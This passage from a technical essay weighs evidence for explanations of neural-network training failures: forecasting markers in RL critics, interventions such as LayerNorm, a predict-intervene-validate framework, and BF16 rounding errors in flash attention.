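| Drop in effective rank since learning began | 0.792 | 0.935 |
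| Share of dormant units | 0.381 | 0.372 |

Dormant units look worse than chance only because of the scoring method. Leaving out a failed run lowers the failure rate among the remaining runs, which lowers the prediction for the omitted run. Without any fitting, the AUC of dormant units was 0.53 on Walker2d and 0.43 on Ant.

The Walker2d result slightly overstates how well g predicts failure, because Bu and colleagues had already seen half of the 64 runs when they chose the window. Without fitting, g had an AUC of 0.875 on those runs and between 0.71 and 0.75 on three later sets. It still predicted failure on the later sets, and stopping runs with a high g saved 9.9% of the steps on held-out Walker2d runs, even after subtracting 80,000 steps for every healthy run stopped by mistake.

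The marker looks like an early stage of the failure, because the loss that triggers the guard measures errors in the same estimates. Bu and colleagues reply that the forecast does more than detect when |Q| is close to the limit. At step 15,000, |Q| in a typical failing Walker2d run still had to grow 122-fold before the guard stopped the run, and 18 of the 33 healthy runs ended with |Q| at or above the lowest level at which any run had failed. These results show that the warning comes early, but they don't rule out that the marker is just an early stage of the failure. In the one-weight run with λ = 11, x's distance from the bottom also has to grow another 122-fold after step ten to reach 755, and the distance at step ten still isn't the cause of the failure.

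### Harder tests of the growth explanation

Bu and colleagues propose that each run has its own growth rate:

log₁₀|Q| = a + g·h(t),

where a is the run's starting level and h is an increasing curve that all runs of a configuration share. A run fails at the step T when log₁₀|Q| reaches a level c, so h(T) = (c − a)/g. If the runs start at about the same level, those with a higher g should fail sooner. They did. The rank correlation between g and the step of failure was −0.64 on Walker2d and −0.96 on Ant.

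Almost any explanation that connects |Q| with failure would predict this, however. A more specific prediction concerns two runs with the same level L at step 15,000. Rearranging the model gives

h(T) = h(15,000) + (c − L)/g,

so the run with the higher g should fail sooner. When the researchers fitted both quantities to the Walker2d runs, the sign was the opposite: at a given level, a higher g went with a lower risk of failure. This is only weak evidence against the model. The correlation between g and L is 0.988, which leaves about 2.4% of the variation in g to estimate the effect from. But it means that the data give no support to the rate as distinct from the level, and the researchers accept this.

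In the simplest mechanism, each update would multiply the estimates by a constant factor, as in the one-weight loss, and log₁₀|Q| would follow a straight line. A line extended from step 15,000 reached the failure level a median of 32,000 steps too early on Walker2d and 16,000 too early on Ant. Its average error on Walker2d was about 33,400 steps, compared with 11,300 for predicting the median failure step for every run.

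The growth had slowed in all 72 failed runs that the researchers checked. Their curve h can bend to fit the slowing, but they let it bend because they had already seen the runs do so. With that freedom, the model predicts only the order of the failures, and on Walker2d even the order followed g much less closely than the model implies. Given the measured starting levels, the correlation between g and the time of failure should be about −0.99, but it was −0.64.

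The drop in effective rank is a serious rival explanation, because it predicted failure about as well as g did. The two also rise together, with a rank correlation of 0.59 on Walker2d and 0.95 on Ant. Growing estimates might reduce the effective rank, a falling effective rank might make the estimates grow, or something else might cause both. The timing doesn't show which of these is right. In 24 failed runs with more frequent measurements, |Q| began to depart from its earlier values in all 24, and the effective rank did in 14. The effective rank typically followed about 500 steps later, but the true lag could easily be zero.

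Results from a third robot, HalfCheetah, rule out some other explanations. Its critics lost much of their rank when learning started, and more than three quarters of their units were dormant. But the guard stopped none of the HalfCheetah runs, and with sixteen updates per step, rewards were still rising at 60,000 steps. Dormant units and an initial loss of rank are therefore not enough to cause this failure. Because rank hardly fell further after learning began, these runs cannot distinguish the later drop in rank from the growth of |Q| as a cause.

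Bu and colleagues also tested an intervention by training 32 new Walker2d seeds twice, once with the ordinary critic and once with LayerNorm, which rescales the signals in each layer to a standard average and spread. Seventeen runs failed with the ordinary critic, and none failed with LayerNorm. LayerNorm lowered g in 31 of the 32 pairs, as the growth explanation requires. But it also cut the typical drop in rank from 0.245 to 0.052 and the typical share of dormant units from 83% to zero, so the researchers don't attribute the result to any one of these three changes. In the pairs where neither run failed, the robots also earned only about a third as much reward with LayerNorm. A better test would compare ordinary and LayerNorm runs with the same g, which should fail equally often if growth is what matters.

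The forecast has not been shown to work for TD3, a related training method. On 31 TD3 runs, the AUC of g was 0.63, with a 95% interval from 0.39 to 0.86, which includes both chance (0.5) and the result for Walker2d. TD3 also failed only at sixteen updates per step, where the researchers had to measure g over a shorter window, so they do not conclude that its failures are harder to predict.

The threshold also has to be refitted for each robot. The one for Ant would have stopped 57 of the 64 Walker2d runs, of which only 31 failed. With a complete mechanism, we could calculate how far to move the threshold for a new robot, as we can with the formula 2/η for a new learning rate.

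### Tests on which rival explanations disagree

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) argues that research on the internal workings of networks still lacks a general logic for deciding when results like these establish a mechanism. It recommends a cycle in which each result leads to new questions and revisions of earlier claims.

Predictions are most useful when the rival explanations disagree about them. The reader left with chances of 46%, 46% and 8% could choose a test that succeeds with probability 0.9 if the marker is the cause and 0.1 otherwise. A success would raise the chance that the marker is the cause from 46% to 89%. For Bu and colleagues, the informative runs would be ones in which |Q| grows quickly while the rank stays high, or the rank falls while |Q| stays small. Howe's artificial language provided a test of this kind, because the marker appeared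 even though induction could not.

Interventions can create such disagreements when ordinary runs do not contain them. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) lists three ways to intervene in a trained network: setting a unit to zero, replacing the calculation that a group of units performs, or patching in an activation (an internal value) that the network produced for a different input. Testing an explanation of training failure requires intervening during training. Wang did this by removing GRPO's division, and Andreyev and colleagues did it by changing the batch size partway through a run.

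Changing only the proposed cause rules out a shared cause. In Bu and colleagues' experiment, one could divide the last-layer weights by ten at step 15,000, both in the critic and in the copy that supplies its targets. |Q|, the size of the critic's estimates, would shrink tenfold, but the rank and the dormant units, which the researchers measured in the previous layer, would at first be unchanged. If |Q| then grew at the old rate and the run failed somewhat later, its growth would look like a stage of a failure caused by something else. If the run stayed healthy even when trained for much longer, the size of the estimates would itself matter.

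An intervention that is either on or off can also work through a side effect. A graded response makes this less likely, especially if the explanation predicts the size of the response. In the one-weight example, raising λ from 11 to 12 should increase the growth per step from 1.2 to 1.4, and lowering λ to 10.5 should reduce the growth to 1.1. A side effect is unlikely to produce all three values.

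A mechanism may also imply conditions under which its effect should disappear. For example, if rounding causes a failure, the failure should vanish when the same calculation is done with more digits. Checking such a condition can rule out the possibility that the intervention just improves training in general.

### Predict, intervene, validate

Bugaud's *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* combines several of these tests in a three-stage proposal, Predict-Intervene-Validate. The researcher first derives a prediction from the mechanism, registers it and tests it on new networks. The researcher then runs interventions with controls and graded doses, and finally tests the claim under new conditions without changing any settings.

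Bugaud tried the procedure on Elman networks, simple networks that read a sequence one item at a time and update an internal state. The proposed mechanism consists of state components that, roughly speaking, stay the same whatever the input is. On 300 new networks, the prediction had an AUC of 0.97. At the registered threshold, 97.8% of the positive predictions were right, and they included 92.0% of the positive cases.

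The registered thresholds rejected 13 of 15 candidate hypotheses, but passing them is only moderate evidence by itself. If all 15 hypotheses were worthless and each had a 5% chance of passing, at least two would pass 17% of the time. An AUC of 0.97 on 300 networks is much harder to explain by luck.

For the second stage, Bugaud edited the networks' weights to disrupt the mechanism, and all 393 edits caused a break. This result depends heavily on the controls, because many edits can damage a network without hitting the right mechanism. Bugaud reports a graded response and controls for confounding factors. In the third stage, the claim held in all 160 cases at 12.5 times the original scale.

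Damaging a mechanism can show that a network needs it, but building the mechanism in is a stronger test because it shows that the mechanism helps to produce the behavior. *Combining Theory and Benchmarks for Length Generalisation*, which studies the same kind of network, describes a training recipe designed to build in a similar mechanism so that the network keeps working on sequences longer than those it was trained on. In a blind test on a new version of the task, the recipe worked in 20 of 20 networks and ordinary training in none of 20.

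The theory also predicts where training designed around the mechanism should fail. Bugaud proves in *Which Regular Languages Admit Provably Correct RNN Implementations?* that the mechanism can exist only for tasks in which a "yes" never turns back into a "no", such as detecting whether a pattern has appeared so far. This rules out tasks such as telling whether a count is even. As predicted, the special training succeeded in all 350 cases on tasks of the "yes stays yes" kind and at most 7% of the time on the others. Ordinary training succeeded on those other tasks 63% to 100% of the time, so they were learnable, and the special training was not better in general.

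These studies explain why trained networks succeed rather than why training fails, but research on training failure could follow their approach. *Combining Theory and Benchmarks for Length Generalisation* also reports that the test for the mechanism gives false positives when a network is too small for its task.

### An explanation supported by a fix

Qiu and Yao (2025) relied almost entirely on intervention in *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails*. They studied a known failure in which GPT-2's loss explodes after several thousand steps of training with flash attention, a memory-saving way to calculate attention, and BF16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant decimal digits. They recorded the batches from one failing run, then reused them in the same order while changing one part of the calculation at a time.

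| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Calculate attention in one piece instead of in blocks | Fails |
| Use flash attention only in layer 2 | Fails |
| Use standard attention only in layer 2 | Stable |
| Calculate the output of attention with more digits | Stable |
| Do so only in six of the parallel parts of attention, called heads | Stable |
| Use more digits only for one multiplication inside that calculation | Stable |

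This search led to a specific rounding error. Attention adds up vectors of values, each multiplied by a weight, and the software first scales the weights so that the largest is exactly 1. If several tokens tie for the largest weight and their values are mostly negative, the rounding errors tend to point the same way. In one example, the exact sum of two numbers is about −4.704, but BF16 stores it as −4.719. The error enters the gradient through the stored output. It pushes the network's weights in a similar direction at every step, so it accumulates instead of cancelling out.

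The fix changes the scaling when there is a tie, so that no weight equals exactly 1. With the fix, the model trained for 600,000 steps without an explosion. The fix also worked with a second optimizer and, for 100,000 steps, in a larger model. Because it makes no difference to the result of attention in exact arithmetic, it can only have worked by changing the rounding, whereas LayerNorm in Bu and colleagues' experiment changed what the network could learn.

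Qiu and Yao did not carry out the first stage of Bugaud's procedure, which is to predict which runs will fail. They knew before they began that their main run had failed, and they note that their analysis covers one specific failure of GPT-2.

### What the fix left unexplained

A later study shows how much can remain wrong after a fix succeeds. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Broken Symmetry in BF16 Attention*, trained a 450-million-parameter model with a newer version of flash attention. Training was healthy for 25 billion tokens, then the gradient grew a thousandfold. They froze the network at 33.6 billion tokens and recalculated only the gradients of two attention layers at higher precision. The network's outputs and loss stayed identical, but the gradient shrank more than a hundredfold. Rounding in those two layers had therefore produced almost all of the gradient.

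Repairing the stored output of attention, which Qiu and Yao's fix also protects, stopped the explosion. But the query gradients still had a typical error of 219% of their size. Chen and colleagues traced the remaining error to a different rounding step. One set of numbers in the gradient calculation should sum to zero, but rounding leaves a small remainder, which is multiplied by keys that can be very large late in training. Restoring the zero sum reduced the typical error to 0.34%.

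Chen and colleagues conclude that stable training is not evidence of correct gradients, and that Qiu and Yao's fix addresses only one of the two sources of error. This refutes the inference that a run has no remaining errors once it stops failing. Qiu and Yao's explanation of their own run could still be correct, since that run used different software and a different model.

Another remedy, subtracting the average key before the calculation, delayed the explosion by about 3 billion tokens but did not prevent it, so the remedy would have counted as successful in a shorter run.

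The study also changes how we should interpret large attention logits, which Wortsman and colleagues used to forecast instability. In Chen and colleagues' runs, the typical logit in the two affected layers reached 40,000 to 50,000 when only the stored output had been repaired, but stayed below 10 with accurate gradients. So the rounding error drove the logits up, and larger logits came with larger keys, which made the error worse. Large logits could still be a good marker in such runs, although they are partly an effect of the rounding error that causes the failure.

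### Is a fix enough without a prediction?

The best defence of Qiu and Yao is that they tested what caused the failure, which a forecast cannot do. They kept the data and its order the same, changed how one quantity was rounded, and the explosion disappeared. The fix also worked with an optimizer and a model size that they had not used to find the explanation. Even a marker that was right on a thousand new seeds might only share a cause with the failure, so these experiments are better evidence of what made a particular run fail than a high AUC is.

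The best reply is that a fix can interrupt a failure far from its origin. Qiu and Yao mention other remedies that stabilize training, including qk-layernorm, and supporters of other explanations could cite those. A single successful run could also be luck. If a configuration fails on half of its seeds, any small change in the arithmetic might save a failing run half the time. Luck is unlikely to explain the consistent pattern in the table, but the researchers used a separate early-warning marker to identify failing configurations quickly, so some of those results may depend on how reliable that marker is.

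I think the defence is right about the run that Qiu and Yao studied, because the fix is strong evidence that biased rounding was a necessary part of that explosion. But I think the reply is right about other runs, since the fix doesn't show how often biased rounding causes them to explode, or why one seed would fail and another would not.

The explanation is precise enough to test. Qiu and Yao tracked the accumulated rounding error over the hundred steps before the failure and found that it kept growing in one direction. A researcher could register a threshold for this error at an early step, predict which of 40 new seeds will explode, and then rerun the same seeds with the fix. If the error predicts the explosions and the fix prevents them, it would be hard to argue that the error and the explosions merely share a cause. If the fix works but the error doesn't predict which seeds explode,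 rounding may be necessary for the failure while something else determines which runs fail.

### When prediction and mechanism come apart

A correct mechanism can also give wrong predictions. *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (Chauhan, 2026), a single-author preprint, gives a small illustration. An AI agent received data from a simulated physical world, often with an altered law of nature, and had to report the law. Chauhan scored separately whether the reported law predicted new data and whether it was the right law. Only 23 of the 60 planned trials had been attempted, and 20 of those gave a law that the software could read.

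| | Right law | Wrong law |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted well | 4 | 6 |
| Predicted badly | 3 | 7 |

In the drag trials, the resistance on a moving object grew with its speed to the power 1.6. All five reported laws predicted well, but only one had the right exponent. In one trial, the agent's fit gave an exponent of about 1.54, but the agent chose linear drag because it was simpler. The new data did not cover conditions in which the two laws differ enough to matter.

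The gravity trials gave the opposite result. The force fell with distance to the power 2.3 instead of 2, and the agent found this exponent in four of five trials, but only one of the five laws predicted the later orbits well enough to pass. Chauhan suggests, after the fact, that small errors in the other numbers built up over many orbits. Similarly, a theory of training failure could describe the process correctly but predict failure thousands of steps too early because of a small error in the growth rate.
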